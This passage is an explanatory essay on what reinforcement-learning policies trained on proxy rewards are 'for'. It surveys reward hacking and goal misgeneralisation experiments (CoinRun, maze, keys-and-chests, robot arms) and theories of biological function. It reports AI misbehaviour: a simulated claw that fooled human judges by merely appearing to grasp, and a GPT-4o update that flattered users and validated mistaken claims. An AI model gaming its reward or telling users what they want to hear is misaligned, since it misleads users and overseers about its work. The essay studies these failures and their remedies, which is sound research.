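# Identifying the function of learned policies trained on proxy rewards

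## Policies, proxy rewards and what is meant by function

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by reward. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score usually stands in for something the designers want but cannot easily measure, such as helpfulness or safe driving, and the trained system can usually do much more than earn a high score. The system might therefore be for earning the score, for serving the designers' aim, or for exercising some more general ability. Which of these is right depends partly on what "for" means, a question philosophers of biology have debated for decades in relation to organs such as hearts and kidneys.

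### How reward shapes a policy

The idea of reinforcement learning came from animal psychology. *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) recounts how Thorndike and Skinner taught cats, pigeons and other animals to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments. In the computer version, the system receives an observation at each step, such as the pixels of a game screen or the text of a conversation so far, and produces an action, such as a move or the next word. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number.

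A system's policy is its mapping from what it observes to what it does. This mapping is usually probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. In current work the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training aims for a high expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Many papers call the trained system an "agent", but "policy" is safer here because it leaves open whether the system plans or wants anything.

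Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, show plainly what reward does. The current policy acts for a while, and the algorithm records each situation, action and reward. For every recorded action it works out which change to the parameters would make that action more likely in that situation, and it scales the change by the sum of the rewards that came afterwards. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on policy optimisation, derives the rule, which in simplified notation is

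θ ← θ + α · average of Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + …)

Here θ is the list of parameters and α is the step size. Suppose an assistant can either agree with a user's mistaken claim or correct it, each with probability 0.5. It agrees, and the user clicks the thumbs-up, which counts as a reward of 1. If each reply has one adjustable score and α is 1, the update raises the probability of agreeing in that situation from 0.5 to about 0.73, regardless of why the user was pleased.

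Training reinforces an action that precedes a reward equally whether or not the action contributed to it. Over many trials, these accidental effects cancel, because the alternatives to an irrelevant action are reinforced by the same amount on average. They do not cancel for a feature that always accompanies the rewarded result. If every helpful reply in training was also agreeable, the updates strengthen both tendencies, and more conversations of the same kind would not separate them.

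### Two things called "proxy"

The intended aim is what the designers want the policy to achieve, and the proxy reward is the reward signal they use in its place during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how the two can conflict. A robot cleans a house with three rooms, and the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the latter twice as much. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable when the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom is also incomplete, but it never reverses the owner's ranking, so an incomplete reward can be harmless. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that once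 the policies considered include all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a signal as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and a policy that optimises the proxy is hacking it if total commuting time ends up longer than under typical human driving. This definition fits how designers choose proxy rewards. They pick a signal that tracks their aim well enough in familiar behaviour, and optimisation then moves the policy away from that behaviour.

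A learned proxy, by contrast, is a feature that the policy itself comes to follow because it went along with reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a game-playing policy that was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to go right instead. They call the learned feature a "proxy reward" and the training reward the "intended objective". This does no harm in their games, where they treat the reward as exactly what the designers want. But when a system learns from people's ratings, the reward itself can differ from what the designers want, and these terms would confuse that fault with the policy learning to follow something other than the reward.

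Learned proxies become apparent under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy encountered in training and those it encounters later. The policy's own behaviour can cause this shift. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a policy to gather apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step episodes, the policy often destroyed every monster, which put it in a situation that had been rare in training. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Policies trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes did not do this.

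Either kind of proxy can occur without the other. Shah and colleagues also studied a policy that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert partner to copy during training. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the policy followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included its past rewards. The reward was correct throughout, but the policy had learned the proxy "follow the partner". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case of faulty reward from earlier work. Human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a grasp. This can be explained without a learned proxy, since the policy was getting the reward that the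 judges gave. The two faults can also occur together, when designers specify the aim imperfectly and the policy then generalises badly from what they specified (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

### An assistant trained on ratings

Both faults could be present in an everyday case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT assistant, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The company starts with a network already trained on a large body of data, tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal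 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off.

The clicks are a proxy reward and helpfulness is the intended aim. The company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so the designers almost certainly did not intend the flattery. Its source is harder to identify, because two different causes might produce the same reply, word for word. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two replies people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model can learn the rule "agreement is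 good" from people's comparisons, and optimising a policy against it then amplifies the rule. In that case the proxy reward is at fault, and a policy that agrees with a false claim gets the full reward. If instead the reward is sound but the users in training were nearly always right, agreeing would nearly always have meant being correct. The policy could then have picked up agreement as a learned proxy, and it would lose reward once it met users who were wrong.

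Ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three openly documented language models, on three tests. By the end of tuning on example responses, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The result doesn't settle the GPT-4o case, because the models in the study learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies rather than live clicks. But it does mean that "what training selected for" has to cover the earlier stages as well as the ratings.

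### Function, goal, capability and behaviour

When we ask whether such an assistant is for getting high ratings, helping people, or handling language in general, it is easy to confuse its function with its capability, behaviour or goal. A smoke alarm illustrates the differences well enough. Its function, or what it is for, is to warn of fire. Its capability is to detect particles in the air, and its behaviour on a given morning may be to go off because of burnt toast. It has no goal, because it pursues nothing. When its battery is flat, it can no longer detect particles, but it is still for warning of fire, which is why we call it broken.

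In a policy, a capability is something that it can reliably do, whether or not anyone trained it for that. Researchers need a way to test for capabilities that a policy happens not to be using, and Shah and colleagues offer a provisional one: a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, for instance by a better prompt, gets it to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Plain performance is a poor guide. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a block fairly well when that was the whole task and did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. They therefore measure how far a model uses the capabilities it has:

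goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its capabilities − random score)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm. If the model builds a tower of 16.5 cm, the value is 0.5. A model with little skill still scores 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

A goal is what a system pursues, and the literature uses the word in a weak and a strong sense. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. The network need not represent the goal, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Ngo and colleagues use a stronger definition, under which a policy must consistently select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Good scores don't establish whether a network does this, because that depends on how it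 works internally. A system can also have a function without having a goal in either sense, as the smoke alarm does. Similarly, a policy's function could be to get high ratings even if nothing in the policy represents ratings.

### Four answers, and why the choice matters

On a historical account, which Butlin draws from the philosophy of biology in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the assistant's function is whichever effect of its dispositions explains why training strengthened them. High ratings are the obvious candidate. On a second account, its function is what its designers intended, which is to help people. A third account considers only what the policy can do now and how its parts contribute to that. On this account, its function is to handle language, an ability that serves for both helping and flattering. On a fourth account, its function is the objective that best explains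 its behaviour, which might be ratings, help, agreement with the user or something that nobody has yet thought to test.

Several hypotheses about a policy's function may fit its behaviour during training equally well. A clear, correct and friendly reply to a sensible question earns a high rating, helps the user, demonstrates fluent language and is consistent with seeking agreement. But if a user presents a loan calculation that contains an error and asks for confirmation that the plan is sound, a policy whose behaviour is best explained by helping will point out the error, one best explained by seeking agreement will confirm the plan, and one best explained by seeking high ratings will do whichever this user is more likely to rate highly.

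Suppose the assistant wrongly confirms the plan. If its function is what the designers intended, it has failed. If its function is to win approval, and the user is delighted, it has succeeded. If its function is a general capacity for language, the fluent wrong answer exercises that capacity as well as a right one would have. Anyone who identifies function with the objective that best explains behaviour will treat the answer as new evidence about that objective, and cannot call it a failure without some other standard.

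The right fix also depends on why the assistant flatters users. If it does so because flattery earns reward, its developers have to change the reward. If the reward is sound but the assistant has learned agreement as a proxy for it, improving the reward signal may do little. The fix is then to train on conversations in which users are often wrong, much as longer episodes fixed the policy that hoarded shields.

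## What trained policies do when the rewarded object is moved

The policy that hoarded shields is one of a series of such cases published since 2021, most of them in small video games. Games suit this research because researchers can rule out a faulty reward as the cause when a policy behaves oddly.

### A coin in an unusual place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, and if there are enough different levels, a policy has to learn to play the game rather than memorise a route.

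Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on 100,000 video game levels in which a coin worth 10 points always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The policy still got past the obstacles and dodged the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A character that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so a count of coins collected needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would touch a coin it could not see. Their trained policy missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so it may have been somewhat attracted to the coin. Two replications found little or no attraction. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm, averaged over ten training runs, and got nearly the same score whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong,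 Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained policy with a crude script that only moves or jumps to the right. On 50,000 levels, the policy got the coin 59.13% of the time and the script 55.50%. The small gap plausibly reflects the policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which the script lacks. In one level, the policy jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

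A modest change in training removes most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the policy missed it much less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Their policy collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no coin had appeared during training.

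### Two proxies in one system

In CoinRun, a policy that heads for the tall wall at the end of the level would behave the same way as one that goes right. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues used the fact that their training method produces both an actor and a critic. Only the actor, which is the policy itself, chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to determine whether a move turned out better than expected. Both process the screen image through the same early layers of the network.

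The critic was shown 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In an analysis of which pixels most affected the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. To test the actor, the end wall was made permeable. The policy reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

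The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but the critic gave high estimates for being at the wall, and the actor moved right. Inferring what the policy pursues from the critic's estimates would therefore give the wrong answer. This could happen even if the critic's estimates tracked the reward perfectly, because the actor may still learn to pursue something else.

Langosco and colleagues need only some plausible proxy that fits the policy's behavior, so they do not claim that "go right" is the only remaining description. All the policy's reward came from coins, yet a coin in the middle of a level barely affects its course. Anyone who assigns the policy a function has to decide which of these facts matters.

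### Corners, colours and keys

The same researchers found a similar pattern in a maze game, where the policy earns a reward for steering a mouse to some cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed it at random after training, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more policies with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the policies kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which shows that a policy can keep relying on a proxy that is often slightly wrong during training.

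These policies do not always go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 new mazes in which the route forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using only three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the policy seems to respond to both.

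Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. This interpretation is reasonable, but a single rule that weighs nearness to the cheese against nearness to the corner might produce the same choices. Saying that the policy learned to go to the corner is too simple under either interpretation.

A test can also separate the rewarded object's features without changing where objects are placed. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the policy to reach lines or yellow objects, and the training reward doesn't distinguish between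 these goals because every rewarded object was a yellow line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the source of this preference by training over 1,000 policies in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that shrinking the image to the policy's resolution made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. This fault could have favoured the gem, but when they corrected it, most policies still chose the gem.

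The better explanation is based on how computers encode colour. The policy receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so a policy can learn to find a yellow line through either. A policy that relies on the red grid has difficulty detecting a green line, so it moves to the yellow gem. A policy that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it then prefers the line. When they gave 100 policies a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The training runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the levels it is trained on. As this explanation predicts, policies that chose a green line over a red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, but the correlation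 was weaker than the researchers expected (R² = 0.56).

So "colour over shape" partly describes an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which can change when the policy is retrained. In a larger sample of 512 policies that learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency. They trained 298 policies to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, in one or two stages, and then tested each policy on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the policies' choices more than colour did. They attributed this to the type of network, which earlier work had found to favour shape in image recognition. Their colours also lacked the ambiguity of yellow, since red, green and blue each used a single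 grid. Together, the two studies suggest that which feature a policy follows depends on details of the images, the network and the training run.

Brown and Young's policies were surprisingly consistent in how they chose between unfamiliar pairs of objects. Training mazes held one rewarded object and at most one other, so the reward placed few constraints on these choices. Brown and Young used three-quarters of each policy's choices to give every object a score for that policy. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the policy would favour 89.73% of the time.

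Earlier training also affected which objects policies favoured. A policy trained first to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, although its most recent rewards came from an object with neither feature. A policy trained first to reach a red diamond and then a red cross gave little weight to the cross shape, because going for red already worked. A simple model based on the whole training history predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version based only on the last stage. Brown and Young used one small type of network and one seed per policy, so given the earlier results on seeds, the averages are more reliable than the results for any single policy.

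In the cases so far, the proxy always or nearly always coincided with the reward. In the keys-and-chests game that Langosco and colleagues built, the proxy is instead a means to the reward. The policy collects keys in a maze, and each chest it opens uses up a key and earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the policy collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it already held.

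Keys were probably an easy goal to learn because the policy came across them more often than it opened chests. "Collect keys" is only a rough description of the behaviour, since the policy also opened chests.

### Losing the goal and losing the ability

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its capabilities under distribution shift but pursues something other than the training reward. In a capability failure, the policy no longer does anything useful. The coloured-spheres policy that Shah and colleagues studied can fail in either way, depending on what the researchers change.

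The correct order of the spheres is different in each episode, and the policy starts each one without that information. It could find the order by trial and error, but following the expert partner is easier. In training the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the policy learned to remember the order and continue alone. The policy got stuck near the top of the map when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, but with its view intact it still got around the obstacles while following the misleading partner.

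A policy that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The policy that followed the misleading partner scored far below zero, because its skill at navigation and imitation allowed it to collect so many penalties.

Training never rewarded the network for following the partner, but it did include a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was. That exercise may have made the partner easier to follow, so explaining the behaviour by reward alone would be incomplete.

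Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with behaviour that looks goal-directed under a formal test. Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Without this condition, a policy that cannot reach the coin in its new position, and so competently does something else, would count as having the wrong goal.

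It therefore helps to measure ability and preference separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a trained policy took about 4 steps on average to reach either object, while a random one took about 96. A policy on its way to one object also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. When they replaced the red line with a blue one, which shares no colour channel with yellow, some policies began to take many more steps. Those policies had partly lost the ability to reach anything, so their choice of object is weak evidence of what they pursue.

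These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. The spheres policy is better evidence on this point because another team had built it for a different purpose.

### Levels that separate the proxy from the reward

The CoinRun result, in which 2% of levels were enough, leaves open how many levels other tasks would need and how to find them without knowing the proxy in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) approaches these questions by sorting levels according to whether they can tell the proxy and the reward apart. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is best at pursuing the proxy also earns the most reward. In a distinguishing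 level, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns much less than the maximum reward, as happens when the cheese is somewhere else.

Ordinary training can provably settle on the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so on average it is at most 0.01 worse than the best policy. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it accepts anything within 0.01 of the best, it may accept this one. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is acceptable. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

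Their remedy is to train on the levels where the policy has the most to gain. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the reward it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax regret training, an adversary (in practice another part of the training program) selects the levels with the highest regret, and the policy is trained to reduce that regret. Always going to the corner is a bad strategy however rare the distinguishing levels are, because the adversary can select only those levels. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose highest regret is 0.01 comes within 0.01 of the best possible expected reward on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it encounters later.

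Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training set from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the policies on such levels.

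With ordinary training, the policy followed the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys-and-chests games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun can't be relied on in other games. Regret-based training generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version edited existing levels to create similar ones and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

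Outside small games, the best possible score is usually impossible to calculate, so the practical versions used the highest score the policy had achieved so far on the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. High scores rarely occur by chance when chests are scarce, so the program underestimated the best possible score and missed the levels where the policy had the most to learn. The methods also can't work without distinguishing levels, unless their edits can create some.

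The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that matter. This is easy to guarantee when the reward is for reaching cheese. For an assistant trained on ratings, conversations in which users are wrong would help only if raters rewarded the assistant for correcting them.

Armstrong and colleagues ran a program that explored 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidates for what the original reward had been for. A person looked at one example of each and chose the coin. After further training on that candidate, the policy got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. Without the person's choice, a policy trained on the average of both candidates got it in 65.42%. The company that owns the method has not published how it works, but the result suggests that a single piece of information from a person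 can resolve an ambiguity that the training reward left open.

As a policy improves, it can bring about situations that were missing from its earlier training, as in the game with the shields. Shah and colleagues trained a policy to chop trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few remain. While the policy was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees, and reward stayed close to zero for a long time before the policy learned to leave some standing. Reward can correct a learned proxy after such a mistake only if the policy can still earn reward afterward. In a version where trees stopped growing back once all were gone, the policy cut down the last one and never recovered.

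### Moving the object in front of a robot

The game policies are tiny by current standards, with 4.8 million parameters in Brown and Young's networks. The closest tests on larger systems come from robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. These models learn mainly by copying recorded demonstrations, so there is usually no proxy reward. But demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity as a coin that never moves. If the soup tin is always in one place, "reach for the soup" and "reach for that place" produce the same movement.

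*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that two models, π0 and π0.5, mostly went to where the object had been during training, even after researchers moved it. π0 reached some objects that had been moved a short distance, but almost none that had been moved more than 30 cm. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the objects stay in place and the instruction names a different one. The four models tested, including π0.5, mostly still went for the original object. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports an earlier test in which researchers showed a robot a single object and asked for another that was absent. The robot grasped the object that was there almost regardless of the request.

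It is harder to tell here than in CoinRun whether the policy has the wrong goal or lacks the ability. A robot that neatly picks up the wrong object has kept its skill at grasping. But an arm that returns to an empty spot may only be replaying a familiar movement with small corrections from the camera, which would also explain why π0 succeeds when the object is moved a short distance but not a long one. In π0.5, the network's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image) followed the object to its new position when the network processed the object's name, but the arm still mostly went to the old position.

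## The view that function is what training selected for

According to the selected-effects theory, the historical account of function, past training determines the function of the CoinRun policy's habit of going right. The habit exists because going right led to the coin during training, so its function is to lead to the coin, whatever happens on later levels. Philosophers developed this theory for biological traits such as hearts, wings and stripes. Whether it applies to neural networks depends on how closely training resembles natural selection and which similarities matter.

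### Functions as past effects

A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is a function of the nose. A theory of function should explain the difference. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, adds two requirements. The theory should account for the fact that biologists often state a function to explain why a trait exists, as when they say that zebras have stripes to deter biting flies. It should also allow a trait to have a function it cannot perform, as a broken arm does.

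The demand for explanation is puzzling, because an effect of stripes seems to explain its own cause. Larry Wright proposed a solution in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits him with the formula that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred flies in the past and striped zebras therefore left more offspring, so the effect that explains today's stripes came before them. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the literature since Wright had in effect been refining his idea.

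Wright's formula has trouble with malfunction, since pumping is not among the results of a heart that cannot pump. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander therefore based function on the history of the whole type. Under Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped, though its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. In later work, Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends on history.

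The view also goes wrong if it counts selection from too long ago. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Several philosophers therefore count only recent selection. The same problem arises when developers train policies in stages. Brown and Young's policies still went for blue objects after a second stage that rewarded only a red cross. If only recent selection counts, the attraction to blue no longer had a function by then.

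### Selection without offspring

Natural selection works through reproduction, and a policy has no offspring, but many selected-effects theorists accept that trial-and-error learning also creates functions. Millikan treats each performance of a learned behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. Garson finds it more natural to say that the learner retains one disposition at the expense of others, and argues that retention is enough. He defines a trait's function as the activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry attracts its father's attention better than a soft one. The effect on the father then explains why the infant cries that way, just as the effect on flies explains why zebras have stripes. The cry can also fail to perform its function, as it does when the father is out of earshot.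 Garson argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory because it accounts for how functions explain traits and how traits can fail to perform their functions should accept it for learning too.

Nicholas Shea reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by a different route, which Butlin follows. Shea lists particular processes that stabilise a feature because of its effects, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for one formula to cover every case. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems in nature that bring about their outcomes robustly, meaning across a range of circumstances.

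### Training in five parts

Butlin finds five elements in any process of selection or learning that gives rise to functions. The zebras and CoinRun show how they correspond.

| Element | Natural selection | Training on CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| An entity whose features can persist or change | A population of zebras with differing coats | A network whose parameters determine how likely each move is |
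| An environment | Grassland with biting flies | Levels with obstacles, monsters and a coin |
| Inputs | The conditions that face each generation | The image on the screen |
| Outputs that affect the environment | The effects of each coat on flies | Moves and jumps |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | Numbers of offspring | 10 points for touching the coin |

In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent moved right before earning points in every successful episode, and the updates strengthened its tendency to go right.

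That tendency persisted because it took the character to the coin, so on Butlin's account its function is to reach the coin. In a test level with the coin halfway along, the same tendency carries the character past it. Its function is still to reach the coin, because its training history hasn't changed, so the policy has failed to perform that function. Similarly, the function of a zebra's stripes is still to deter flies, even in a zoo that has none.

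In this comparison, points correspond to offspring. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, although hearts that pumped became common only because their owners had offspring. Similarly, touching the coin is the effect that training selected for, and the points are the feedback that led to its selection.

Training strengthened the simulated claw's behaviour because the claw looked as if it was grasping the ball, although it wasn't. On the selected-effects theory, looking like a grasp is therefore the behaviour's function, and the policy performs it well. The designers wanted a real grasp, but their wish did not determine which behaviour training kept. When a proxy reward differs from the intended aim during training, the theory therefore implies that the policy's function is to do what the proxy rewards.

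Millikan's version leaves room for a second answer. She distinguishes direct functions, which come from a trait's own history of selection, from derived functions, which a thing has because a mechanism with a function produced it. Suppose engineers build a training algorithm to produce policies that grasp balls. The claw policy would then have the derived function of grasping but fail to perform it. Millikan expects such failures, since a mechanism working under abnormal conditions can produce things that cannot perform their functions (*In Defense of Proper Functions*). Training with judges who mistake a hovering claw for a grasp is plausibly such a condition.

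The same behaviour would then have the direct function of looking like a grasp and the derived function of grasping. Garson accepts that functions can conflict. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but through learning it can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. He regards such conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory. For trained policies, however, they mean that a full training history does not settle whether a policy's function is to earn the proxy reward or to achieve the intended aim. We also have to decide whether functions pass from an algorithm to its products, and if they do, the engineers' intentions matter after all.

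### Functions of features and goals of systems

The account so far assigns a function to a tendency within the policy. Something can have a function without having goals, as the heart does. Butlin argues that only some kinds of learning produce a system that has goals.

His example of a system without goals is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In supervised learning, AlexNet assigned a probability to each category for a given image, and the training algorithm then adjusted its parameters to make the correct label more probable. Patterns of activity that went with pandas came to produce the answer "panda", and training preserved them for that reason, so they have a function. But AlexNet's answer did not affect which image came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

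A network called DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, was in a different position. In a game, a move that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a place where points are available. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it shifts its estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

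Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there according to current estimates, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Suppose a character can stay on the ground and earn 1 point, which ends the episode, or jump to a ledge and earn nothing. From the ledge, one more move earns 10 points and also ends the episode. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. The first time the character makes the move from the ledge, the estimate for that move rises to 10. The next time it jumps to the ledge, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for jumping rises to 9. The system now rates jumping above staying on the ground, because jumping leads to the move that earns 10 points.

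Butlin describes such learning as sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the learning, and the learning must serve to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. When both conditions hold, one can explain an output by its contribution to reward over the episode. Because the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode, this explanation attributes a goal to the system rather than a function to one of its parts.

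The conditions exclude some systems that engineers study as reinforcement learning. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because pulling one lever does not change the situation in which it pulls the next. A program that calculates the best route from a map supplied by its programmers does not qualify either, because it has not learned anything. Butlin does include a method that averages the total reward that followed each action without recording where the action led. The policy gradient rule similarly scales each change by the sum of later rewards. By this standard, the CoinRun policy has a goal. Training strengthened its jumps over early obstacles because a coin came many moves later. The policy keeps the goal when training stops, because past learning still explains its moves.

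On Butlin's view, the CoinRun policy's goal is greater reward, even as it runs away from the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues describe the same policy as pursuing something other than reward. The two descriptions are compatible because Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard of success that comes from a system's history. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. The policy can therefore have the goal of reward in his sense without representing reward or being able to find another way to it. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves a stronger status for systems that search forward through a model of their environment. He argues that these systems may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

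### A leaking hose and a pile of rocks

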